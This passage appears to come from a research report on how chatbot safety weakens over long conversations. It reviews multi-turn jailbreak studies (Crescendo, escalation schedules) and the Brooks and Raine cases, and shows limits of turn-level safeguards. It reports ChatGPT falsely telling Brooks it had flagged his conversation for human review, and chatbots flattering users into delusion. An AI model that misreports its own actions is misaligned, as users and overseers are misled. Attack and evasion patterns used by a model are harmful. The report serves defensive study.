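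Huang and colleagues then gave 16 models the real conversation up to each user message, including ChatGPT's original replies, and had each model write the next reply. They tested these replies with 728 checks, each pairing a conversation with one rule. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of checks each one failed, next to its results on a separate, larger set of opening messages.

| Model | Opening messages, checks failed | Multi-turn set, checks failed | Multi-turn conversations with a violation |
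|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 54.7% | 52.2% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.9% | 68.5% | 90.8% |

Most models did worse on the multi-turn set, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed more than twice as many checks there. But the comparison doesn't isolate drift. A model failed a check if any of its replies, including the first, broke the rule, so longer conversations offered more chances to fail. The first reply was clean only in ChatGPT's version, so another model could fail a check at the start and never get any worse.

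A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring drift. Huang and colleagues had three older models continue 270 conversations with a simulated user for three more exchanges. When a model's first reply had followed a rule, the model broke that rule within the next three exchanges in 45.9% of cases. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the opening messages were known to provoke such violations and the model might also have broken the rule on a second attempt at the first reply. The failure rate in these cases rose from 25.6% in the second exchange to 31.5% in the fourth, which is better evidence of drift.

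The violations are mostly mild. Engagement hooks, flattery and deliberately human-sounding speech make up 69% of the multi-turn checks. Judges also disagree about some of them. GPT-5.4 flagged engagement hooks in 79.3% of replies to opening messages, while Claude Opus 4.6, the judge for the published rates, flagged them in 49.3%. Huang and colleagues describe a violation as behavior that earlier research links to risk, which is less than demonstrated harm. Their results show that warmth and flattery appear in real conversations that began without them, but not how often such conversations end with someone getting hurt.

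### Honest curiosity

Topic narrowing is different because the harm lies in the information. Suppose a user who has just had a burglar alarm fitted asks how its sensors work, then why it went off by mistake, and then what it would fail to detect. The last answer could help a burglar, even though the user is asking about her own house.

Persona drift is an unlikely explanation for such a case. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, technical questions and requests for explanations kept models near the assistant end of the axis and could even return a model that had moved away from it. After a jailbreak turned Qwen into a broker of insider information, it consistently answered unethical questions. A series of how-to questions then returned it to its normal range, and it refused a question about fake passports in half of the attempts.

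The stronger argument comes from research on attacks. In the Crescendo attack, earlier text in the conversation gradually weakens a model's safeguards. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that this may happen whatever the user intends, which is plausible because the same words have the same effect on a model whoever writes them.

Innocent people may not write the kind of sequence that Crescendo relies on. They might change the subject, lose interest or be satisfied with a general answer. Real chat logs could show how often honest questions lead to dangerous detail, but EUDAIMONIA can't, because its filters discard requests for information. Only 9.6% of users' second messages passed the filters, mainly because the automated judge classed most follow-up questions as information seeking.

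## What happened in documented cases of drift, and did message-level checks notice?

In two of the best-documented cases of drift, those of Allan Brooks and Adam Raine, checks on single messages produced warnings. But a researcher ran the checks in Brooks's case months later, and the claim that they ran at the time in Raine's case comes from a lawsuit that is still open.

### Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, began a conversation with ChatGPT about pi. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes his opening question as innocuous. He spent about 300 hours in the conversation over about three weeks. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

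Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years, analyzed the transcript with Brooks's permission. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential. According to Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), ChatGPT also told Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, that the fate of the world was in his hands, and that signals from his future self were evidence he couldn't die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report the internet weaknesses to the US National Security Agency.

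Brooks had no harmful goal, so this was natural drift, and it looks like a case of amplification. A recent change to the product may have contributed. According to Toronto Life, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that let ChatGPT remember details from a user's earlier chats. After that, a new chat did not guarantee a fresh start.

Once Brooks realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it would escalate the matter internally. When he doubted this, it claimed that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later it told him that human reviewers would treat the conversation as a high-severity incident.

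ChatGPT had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot can't start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. OpenAI's systems might still have flagged something, but ChatGPT's claims aren't evidence that they did.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, and his message gave the company a much clearer warning than any classifier could. He described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. In the first personal reply, support explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the information it stored about him. He asked for someone in Trust & Safety or the legal team and got a general message about chatbots making things up. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and got no further.

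### What the classifiers flagged, and when

Adler also ran the transcript through automatic classifiers that OpenAI had developed earlier in 2025 and released publicly as part of research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

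These results describe what the classifiers found afterwards, not what OpenAI saw in May 2025. In an interview with Nolan (2025), for *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Adler said that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", which could suggest that the classifiers were running and nobody was looking. But in his written analysis, he says only that the signs were there "if someone at OpenAI had been using the safety tools they built". Landymore adds that OpenAI has not said whether it uses them.

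The percentages are also hard to interpret without a comparison. If the same classifier flagged 80% of messages in ordinary conversations, a rate of 85% would mean almost nothing. The earlier tests on real chats suggest this is a serious concern, because flattery is common in conversations where nobody becomes delusional.

A larger collection of transcripts has the same limitation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labeled each message after reading it and the three before it. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, close to the rates for Brooks. But the study has no comparison group of ordinary users, and the researchers warn that their labels aren't meant to be unique to delusional conversations.

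More specific signs were less common. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. The researchers confirmed only 69 user messages that expressed suicidal thoughts. A check that looked only for suicidal thoughts would have had nothing to flag in most of this material, including long stretches where a delusion was growing.

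### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. On August 26, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, gives the parents' account. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death.

The family alleges that Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork such as geometry and chemistry. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely and numb, and then that he was having thoughts of suicide. According to the family, ChatGPT validated those thoughts, drew him away from the people close to him, and later gave him information about suicide methods.

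If this account is right, Adam did not begin with a plan to get harmful output. But some of his messages would have worried anyone who read them in isolation, while Brooks's were mostly about mathematics and inventions, and this difference matters for safeguards.

The lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems still never stopped a conversation.

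A safeguard with a 50% threshold for action would not have acted on more than half of the flagged messages, and one with a 90% threshold would not have acted on about 94% of them.

Heavier use may explain part of the increase in flags. The lawyers also allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If a "chat" means a message, he and ChatGPT exchanged more than 2,000 messages a week by the end, and only about 1% of them were flagged. An average of all the scores might have looked reassuring, but a weekly count of flags would have shown a steep rise.

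The last image Adam uploaded allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk, although the lawyers argue that months of earlier conversation made its meaning clear. If that is correct, the check failed to detect the danger when it was greatest.

The scores alone don't prove that OpenAI had them while Adam was alive, because anyone with access to a moderation tool can run it on old messages. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI did have them then. They also allege that the company could analyze whole conversations for signs of a crisis. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported a related claim from the lawsuit, that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations.

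### OpenAI's reply and the litigation

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in a November 2025 court filing. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors going back several years before he first used it.

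OpenAI's figure and the family's figures can both be right. If they are, ChatGPT responded to the danger in many separate messages, often by suggesting help, and then carried on with the conversation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* repeats the family's claim that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, but word counts like this are weak evidence because some of those mentions may have been part of the advice to get help.

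In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated the Raines' lawsuit and eleven others against OpenAI into a single proceeding, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the plaintiffs' motion, which covers eight of the twelve, including the Raines'. Five of those eight concern deaths. Brooks is also suing OpenAI.

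Basic legal questions remain open, including whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. This matters because the Raines rely partly on product liability law. National Law Review notes that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

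IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (October 2026) reported three more lawsuits in the same court, one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court appears to have ruled yet on the facts of the Raine case.

### OpenAI's statement of August 26, 2025

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. The company attributed this to the model's own behavior, writing that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It didn't explain what causes the decline or how long a conversation has to be before it starts.

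OpenAI described other weaknesses that don't depend on conversation length. ChatGPT had sometimes produced content that its filters should have blocked, usually because a classifier rated the content as less serious than it was. The company planned to adjust the thresholds. It also gave the example of a user who enthusiastically says he can drive around the clock because he went two nights without sleep and concluded he is invincible. ChatGPT might not recognize the danger and might encourage him by responding with curiosity, even though the whole problem appears in one message.

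The statement describes human review only for users who seemed to be planning to harm others. For users at risk of self-harm, OpenAI described supportive replies, hotline referrals and automatic blocking of unsafe answers. It did not refer those cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Nothing in the description suggests that a growing number of self-harm warnings would have led to a stronger response, though OpenAI has changed its safeguards since then.

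The Raines' lawyers treat the statement as an admission that OpenAI knew about a defect and kept selling the product. OpenAI wrote that it had learned about the problem "over time" but did not say when.

The lawyers also cite test results from the safety report OpenAI published with GPT-5. By their reading, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, got a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but only 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. The multi-turn test may also have contained harder requests, so length may explain only part of the difference.

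### Warnings that nobody added up

A turn-level safeguard can miss a dangerous conversation because no single message contains a sign of danger. It can also detect many signs and still fail if nothing adds them up or acts on them. The Brooks transcript and most of the alleged Raine scores point to this second kind of failure, but the 0% score for Adam's last image is an exception.

The right safeguard depends on whether single messages contain weak signs of drift. If they do, an operator may be able to detect much more of it with an existing classifier just by counting its flags. If they contain none, the safeguard has to interpret each message in light of the earlier ones.

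An example with invented numbers shows how much counting flags can help. Suppose a classifier flags 85% of a chatbot's messages in delusional conversations and 50% in ordinary ones. A single flag is nearly useless, since half of all ordinary messages get one too. But if the operator looks at 20 messages at a time and acts only when at least 15 are flagged, and the flags are independent, this rule catches about 93% of the delusional stretches and wrongly picks out about 2% of the ordinary ones.

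Flags within a real conversation are not independent. A user who asks for feedback on a poem may get twenty flattering replies in a row, so the false-positive rate would probably be higher than 2%. With hundreds of millions of users, even a 2% rate would produce far too many false positives for people to review. The example also assumes a large difference between delusional and ordinary conversations, which Adler's percentages can't establish.

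Counting flags might also do little against gradual escalation. The flags in the Brooks case were for ChatGPT's excessive agreement, and the alleged flags in the Raine case were for open references to self-harm. An attacker who keeps each message acceptable may trigger few flags.

A better count also helps only if it leads to a response. Brooks fully described what had gone wrong to OpenAI's support team, and the team failed to escalate it.

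### How common this is, and what caused the harm

These cases can't show how often conversations drift into harm. They became public because the consequences were serious enough for a newspaper or a court, so they leave out anyone who got one strange reply and closed the app. In October 2025 Nolan reported that researchers had estimated at least 17 reported delusional spirals after long chatbot conversations, but that count doesn't give a rate.

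The study by Moore and colleagues can't provide one either. Many of its 19 participants came from a support group, and others had already told their stories to journalists. The researchers also left out transcripts that showed no evidence of delusions.

According to PolitiFact, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of all its weekly users have conversations that show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't show how many conversations drift, because some of these people were probably suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have received a helpful reply.

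The estimate also comes from a company with an interest in the result. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

The cases also can't establish what caused the outcome. In the Raine case, both sides rely on the same chat history and draw opposite conclusions from it. The history can show what ChatGPT wrote and whether Adam had described earlier suicidal thoughts, but not what would have happened if ChatGPT had ended the conversations or if he had never used it.

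Brooks had no earlier mental illness, which makes it more plausible that the chatbot played a large part. But ChatGPT's tendency to agree, its new memory, the length of the conversation and Brooks's own hopes were all present at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Google's Gemini eventually helped him break free of the delusion, but it was a different model and presumably didn't have the three weeks of shared history. We therefore can't tell from his recovery whether the model or the history had done more to keep him convinced.

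## Is it the length of the conversation or the user's plan that weakens a model's refusals?

Experiments so far suggest that an attacker's planning weakens a model's refusals more than the length of the conversation does, but none includes the comparison that would settle the question. If length alone can weaken refusals, escalation and drift share a cause, and anyone who chats for hours is at risk. Ordinary users are safer if planning is the main cause, but then a fix for one problem may not help with the other.

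A user's plan can affect a chatbot only through the messages the user sends, so the question is whether refusals weaken because of the amount of earlier text or because of its content and order. A longer conversation may also just give the user more attempts.

### A persistent user over 101 messages

Salmani and Lewis, in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models in much longer conversations than most safety tests use. They used two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the guard model Llama Guard 4 labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

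They measured length by "depth", the number of individual messages after the opening request, so depth 11 is the chatbot's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. Up to depth 11, they generated two versions of every message and followed every branch, which gave 2,048 paths per conversation tree. The number of paths doubles with each message, so for the long test they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request.

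| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline in safe replies came early, so it wasn't proportional to the length of the conversation. Their share fell by 39 to 57 percentage points by the sixth reply, and by only another 16 to 23 points over the next 45.

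Having more attempts doesn't directly explain the decline either, because each rate covers only the replies at that depth. A model with a constant 10% chance of failing would give 90% safe replies at every depth. But if a model rarely recovers after its first unsafe reply, repeated attempts would still make the rate fall.

The user's messages became less openly harmful as the conversations went on. After about depth 30 to 40, Llama Guard labeled roughly half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the chatbot's replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis infer that the replies depend on the conversation's history, not only on the latest message.

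This is probably right, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that Llama Guard may label a message safe even though the user still wants the same thing. For example, a request to explain the second step again is harmless by itself but dangerous after a reply about weapons. They also relied on a single judge, and they note that a judge scoring the full conversation may be influenced by its hostile content. The simulated user is a safety-trained model playing an attacker, and it may not have kept up that role over a hundred messages.

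The main gap on the question of length is that Salmani and Lewis simulated only hostile users. Without benign users in equally long conversations, their experiments can't separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure. They acknowledge that depth, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier replies all change together, and that their experiments don't isolate any of them.

### Matching the length and changing the plan

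Li and colleagues tried to separate these factors in their August 2026 survey. In one experiment, they put 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test collection, to four models in three ways. They asked directly, asked again with small changes of wording after each refusal (up to ten times), or used an existing escalation attack that starts from safe, related topics. The escalation also had a limit of ten turns, probably meaning exchanges. GPT-4o scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success.

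| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, while escalating raised it by 39 to 62. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the way a conversation is organized matters, not just its length.

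However, the repeated requests are a poor stand-in for length. When a model keeps refusing, its history fills up with refusals, which are usually short. If models tend to follow patterns in recent text, as the Crescendo paper suggests, these refusals should also make another one more likely. The experiment therefore compares escalation with a history that may protect the model, rather than with neutral text of the same length.

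Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison. They asked seven open-weight models a series of preliminary questions, each labeled for how malicious it was, followed by one of 50 harmful requests. In one version the malice rose step by step, in another it stayed low throughout, and in a third the levels came in random order. All three versions had the same number of turns.

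The rising order did much better than the low-level questions on Llama-3 (82% against 46%) and Gemma-2-9B (72% against 48%). The two versions scored within 10 points of each other on the other five models, and identically on both Vicuna models. Random order did far worse than either on the Vicuna models, at 24% and 28%, but matched the rising order on Mistral.

A 10-point difference is five of the 50 requests, so the smaller gaps may be noise. In a related experiment by the same team, an evenly rising schedule got 96% on ChatGLM, compared with 74% for the rising order here.

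The results for the low-level questions matter for ordinary users. The gains in success rate that Li and colleagues list for each version imply that five of the seven models started at 6% or less. After only low-level questions, the same five reached 46% to 96%. A conversation can apparently weaken refusals a great deal without escalating. But these questions were still somewhat malicious, so the result doesn't show that harmless conversation would do the same.

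Stronger evidence that the user's plan matters comes from comparisons that changed only the plan. Li and colleagues kept the number of steps and the final level of malice fixed and varied only the spacing between steps. The average success rate ranged from 71% to 90%, and on Qwen2 it ranged from 10% to 100%. Because the number of steps stayed the same, the length of the conversation can't explain these differences.

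They also compared attackers with different planning abilities, giving each the same limit of seven turns and the same number of retries. Against GPT-4o, an attacker with one fixed plan succeeded 54% of the time, while one that used a language model to choose among several plans and revise them succeeded 82% of the time. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash, the rates were 27% and 47%.

### More attempts

On a skeptical view, multi-turn attacks work mostly by giving the attacker more chances. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 65% of the time, even without escalation. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a higher success rate may come from better prompts, a better policy for choosing the next move, or a larger search budget. Published attacks usually combine all of these, so it is hard to tell which is responsible.

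The experiment with repeated requests is evidence against the simplest version of this view. On GPT-4o, a single direct request succeeded 12% of the time, and allowing ten attempts raised that to only 18%. If every request had an independent 12% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would have raised the rate to 72%, almost exactly the rate for escalation.

There are two likely reasons for the shortfall. Some requests may fail however often the attacker tries, and a model that has refused once may be more inclined to refuse again in the same conversation. An attacker could avoid the second effect by opening a new conversation for each attempt, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

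*MultiBreak* (2026) gives each attack only one attempt, so no attack benefits from starting over. It still finds that multi-turn conversations succeed more often than single adversarial prompts written for the same harmful goals. However, a multi-turn conversation contains several messages, and the model can fail on any of them.

Li and colleagues found that ActorAttack, a method that approaches the same target from several directions, succeeded more often as they increased the number of approaches from one to five, though with diminishing returns. Removing the chain of reasoning that led up to the harmful request cut success substantially. Trying more approaches therefore seems to help a planned attack, but it doesn't replace the plan.

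### What changes inside the model

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) looks for an explanation in the model's activations. It studies five successful Crescendo conversations, using Llama-3-8B and a version of it with "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful content.

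In earlier research, circuit breakers cut the success rate of various single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. But automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the original.

To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from single exchanges, some harmful and some harmless. It was more than 99% accurate on new examples of the same kind. They then fed the models the final harmful reply from each attack and varied only how much of the original conversation came before it.

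The classifier generally labeled less of the reply as harmful when more of the earlier conversation was included. The sharpest drop usually came from adding just one earlier exchange. The researchers suggest that because no message in the attack has an openly harmful context, the model's internal state stays close to its state during harmless conversations, right up to the harmful answer. This differs from losing the assistant character, which may be a reason to doubt that activation capping would stop it.

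Bullwinkel and colleagues also pasted the whole conversation into a single user message. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. The attack therefore depended on the text rather than the number of turns. This also counts against the idea that models give special weight to text they wrote themselves, since the same text now appeared to come from the user.

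When the researchers prevented the model's earlier replies from influencing the final one, the share of the final reply labeled harmful rose in some conversations and barely changed in others. The share rose consistently when they replaced the history with a direct harmful request. The user's careful wording therefore seems to account for much of the lower share in the original conversations, and the model's earlier replies sometimes contribute.

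Five conversations with two versions of one small model are limited evidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that the classifier was trained only on single exchanges, so it may have reacted to some other difference between those and the Crescendo conversations. They did not test whether the classifier would also judge the same harmful reply to be harmless after an unrelated, harmless conversation. If it did, the effect would have little to do with the attack.

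### Honest users and unreliable answers

Models can perform worse over a conversation even without an attacker. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions for ordinary tasks, such as writing code and querying a database, into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per exchange. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was about 65%, compared with 90% when the models got the full instruction at once. To check that the drop didn't come from splitting the instructions rather than spreading them over several messages, they also tested a version with all the pieces listed in one message.

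The models tended to guess at missing details, give a complete answer too early, and keep relying on it after new information had made it wrong. An early concession to a harmful request could persist in a similar way. But Laban and colleagues measured task performance, not refusals. A model that loses track of a task may also give an attacker worse instructions.

Length doesn't explain this decline well either, since performance already dropped in conversations with only two exchanges. The decline seems to start as soon as the user spreads information over more than one message, which honest users often do.

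### The tipping-point formula

In October 2026 the press reported on a formula by two physicists at George Washington University that predicts when a chatbot's output will turn from good to bad. In a February preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) explain the switch by how a language model's attention mechanism weighs earlier text when choosing what comes next.

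They represent each part of the conversation so far as a vector $P_i$, a typical good output as $B$ and a typical bad one as $D$. The dot product of two vectors, such as $P_i \cdot B$, is larger when they point in similar directions. The formula estimates $n^*$, the number of good outputs before the first bad one:

$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i \cdot B - P_i \cdot D)\, e^{P_i \cdot B / T}}{(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\, e^{B \cdot B / T}}$$

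The top of the fraction measures how strongly the conversation so far favors a good output, and the bottom measures how far each new good output pulls the model toward a bad one. The exponential terms are attention weights, and $T$ controls how much they differ. Suppose, for simplicity, that the weights are all equal, the conversation favors good output by 0.6, and each good output reduces that lead by 0.2. The model then produces three good outputs before it switches to bad output.

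If the conversation already favors a bad output, the model tips immediately. If it favors a good one and $B \cdot D$ is smaller than $B \cdot B$, each good output makes the next more likely, and the model never tips. In this theory, whether a longer conversation makes a model more or less safe depends on its content.

This fits the earlier tests on delusional conversations, in which a longer history made some models riskier and others more protective. It differs from the physicists' previous account, *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, in which Johnson and Huo (2025) blamed "the AI's attention spreading so thin it suddenly snaps". That sounds more like an effect of length alone. A follow-up to the newer theory, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), recalculates the forecast at every turn.

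The order of questions also matters. According to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Johnson and Huo asked GPT-2 about vaccines, hurting others and self-harm. When the vaccine question came first, the answers to all three were acceptable. When it came last, the answers that followed were concerning. A user could easily choose either order without meaning harm.

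The evidence for the formula is limited. In the preprint, Johnson and Huo tested 18 combinations of model and prompt, and the formula was right in 16. But a rule that always predicted immediate tipping would have been right in 13, so few of the tests could show whether the formula predicts better than that rule. Delayed tipping, the more interesting case for long conversations, was rare in these tests.

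News reports on the published version give somewhat different results. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports correct predictions in 19 of 21 cases across seven small, older models, while Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports 18 of 19 cases of "tipping". The two counts may cover different subsets.

A more serious problem is that the formula leaves out safety training, an objection that UA.News' *Physicists propose formula for detecting undesirable AI responses* attributes to Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield. The models tested include GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, which predict text but, unlike modern assistants, have not learned to refuse harmful requests. Johnson replied that advanced systems work on the same mechanical principles and that the tests included models with billions of parameters.

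His reply may be enough to defend the formula as a description of attention, but we still can't learn about refusals from the tests, because a model without refusal training has no refusals to weaken. Johnson and Huo accept in the preprint that safety training could in principle separate good and bad outputs enough to prevent tipping, but they argue that a new subject or an adversarial prompt could bring the problem back.

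### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would end every conversation with the same harmful request and change only what comes before it. The baseline would be a gradual escalation, and each of the other versions would remove something from it.

| What comes before the final request | What it would mean if refusals weakened as much as after escalation |
|---|---|
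| Harmless conversation about an unrelated subject | Length is enough |
| An honest user's questions about the same subject | The subject is enough, without a plan |
| The attacker's messages in random order | The content matters, but the order doesn't |
| Nothing, but with the same number of attempts in new conversations | More attempts are enough |

Researchers would have to match the conversations by amount of text as well as number of turns, since a refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer. They should repeat the comparison at several lengths and on current models. Judges should see the final request and reply but not the history, so that a hostile conversation can't affect their scores.

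The final request is the hardest part to design because in a real escalation it often refers back to earlier replies, so it would make no sense after a conversation about gardening. A self-contained request would solve this, but it might also make the attack fail, as more direct wording did in the Crescendo tests. It would be best to test both kinds, and to use the one that refers back only when the conversation contains what it refers to.

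Even then, the experiment would show only how vulnerable a model is after an honest conversation. Most honest users never make a harmful request, and natural drift often involves nothing a model would normally refuse. To study drift itself, researchers would need to let real users write the last message too and check whether the replies become more harmful as those conversations get longer.

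## Can a safeguard that judges one message at a time tell the two apart?

A safeguard that judges one message at a time can tell attackers from honest users only to the extent that their individual messages differ. Attackers who escalate gradually try to make each message look ordinary. In natural drift, the user's messages are ordinary, so the safeguard may not find anything in them to flag.

### Two conversations that end in the same question

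Suppose a man wants to get into his former girlfriend's home, but she has changed the lock. He asks a chatbot what kinds of lock are common on front doors, then how landlords choose between them, and finally, "Which common door lock is easiest to open without the key?" In another conversation, a woman who has just moved house asks whether her new front door has a good lock and why her insurer wants a different one. Then she asks the man's last question, word for word.

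If the chatbot gives both users working instructions for getting through a locked door, the first conversation is a successful escalation and the second is natural drift. A turn-level safeguard that checks only the final question gets the same input both times. If it scores the question 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 lets both users through and a threshold of 0.3 stops both. A larger classifier might score the question differently, but it would still give both users the same score. If the classifier has a random element, it is equally likely to flag either user.

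The man's earlier messages don't help the safeguard much either, because it scores each one alone, and a question about how landlords choose locks could easily come from a landlord.

*DeepContext* (2026), which proposes a detector with memory, similarly describes guard models such as Llama Guard 4 as effective on single exchanges but unable to connect a harmless opening with an attack that emerges later.

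### A limit on every turn-level detector

The same reasoning sets a limit on how well a turn-level safeguard can do across all messages. Let $P(u)$ be the probability that a message picked at random from attacks is $u$, and let $Q(u)$ be the same probability for benign conversations. The total variation distance $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of messages $A$:

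$$d(P, Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The distance is 0 if attackers and honest users send every message equally often, and 1 if they never send the same message.

Now let $f(u)$ be the probability that the safeguard flags message $u$, which for most safeguards is either 0 or 1. Its recall on single messages is the sum of $f(u)P(u)$ over all messages, and its false-positive rate is the sum of $f(u)Q(u)$. Subtracting one from the other gives:

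$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} = \sum_u f(u)\,[P(u) - Q(u)] \;\leq \sum_{u:\,P(u) > Q(u)} [P(u) - Q(u)] = d(P, Q)$$

The inequality holds because the right-hand sum keeps every positive term in full and drops every negative one. That sum equals $d$ because no other set of messages gives a larger difference between $P$ and $Q$. A safeguard reaches the limit if it flags exactly the messages more common in attacks.

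*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same limit to telling human writing from model-written text, but the limit holds for any two sources of text.

To see the limit in numbers, suppose that people who talk to a chatbot about locks only ever send four messages, with these invented frequencies:

| Message | Share of attack messages | Share of benign messages |
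|---|---|---|
| How does a lock work? | 50% | 60% |
| Which lock should I buy? | 10% | 17% |
| Which lock is easiest to open without the key? | 25% | 20% |
| Would anyone notice that a lock had been opened? | 15% | 3% |

The last two messages are more common in attacks, by 5 and 12 percentage points, so the distance is 17 points. A safeguard that flags both has a recall of 40% and a false-positive rate of 23%. No turn-level rule can achieve a larger gap between these two rates, whatever model it uses. An operator might still prefer to flag only the last message, which catches 15% of attack messages but wrongly flags far fewer honest users.

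Nobody can calculate this distance exactly for real chats, because most messages longer than a few words are unique. But any detector gives a minimum estimate. If it catches 60% of attack messages and flags 10% of benign ones in a large, representative sample, the distance must be around 50 points or more. A poor result is less informative, because the detector may have missed a difference that exists.

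Li and colleagues call safety mechanisms that check only the current turn "structurally insufficient" against multi-turn attacks. The limit supports this claim for attacks whose messages closely resemble ordinary ones. But if an attacker is careless in even one message, a turn-level safeguard may detect it.

### When one flag is enough

An operator could treat a whole conversation as suspicious as soon as the safeguard flags any message in it. If the safeguard flags each message with probability $p$, independently of the others, it flags a conversation of $n$ messages with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. Suppose the rate is 3% for messages in attacks and 1% for messages in benign conversations:

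| Messages checked | Attacks flagged | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 20 | 46% | 18% |
| 50 | 78% | 39% |
| 100 | 95% | 63% |

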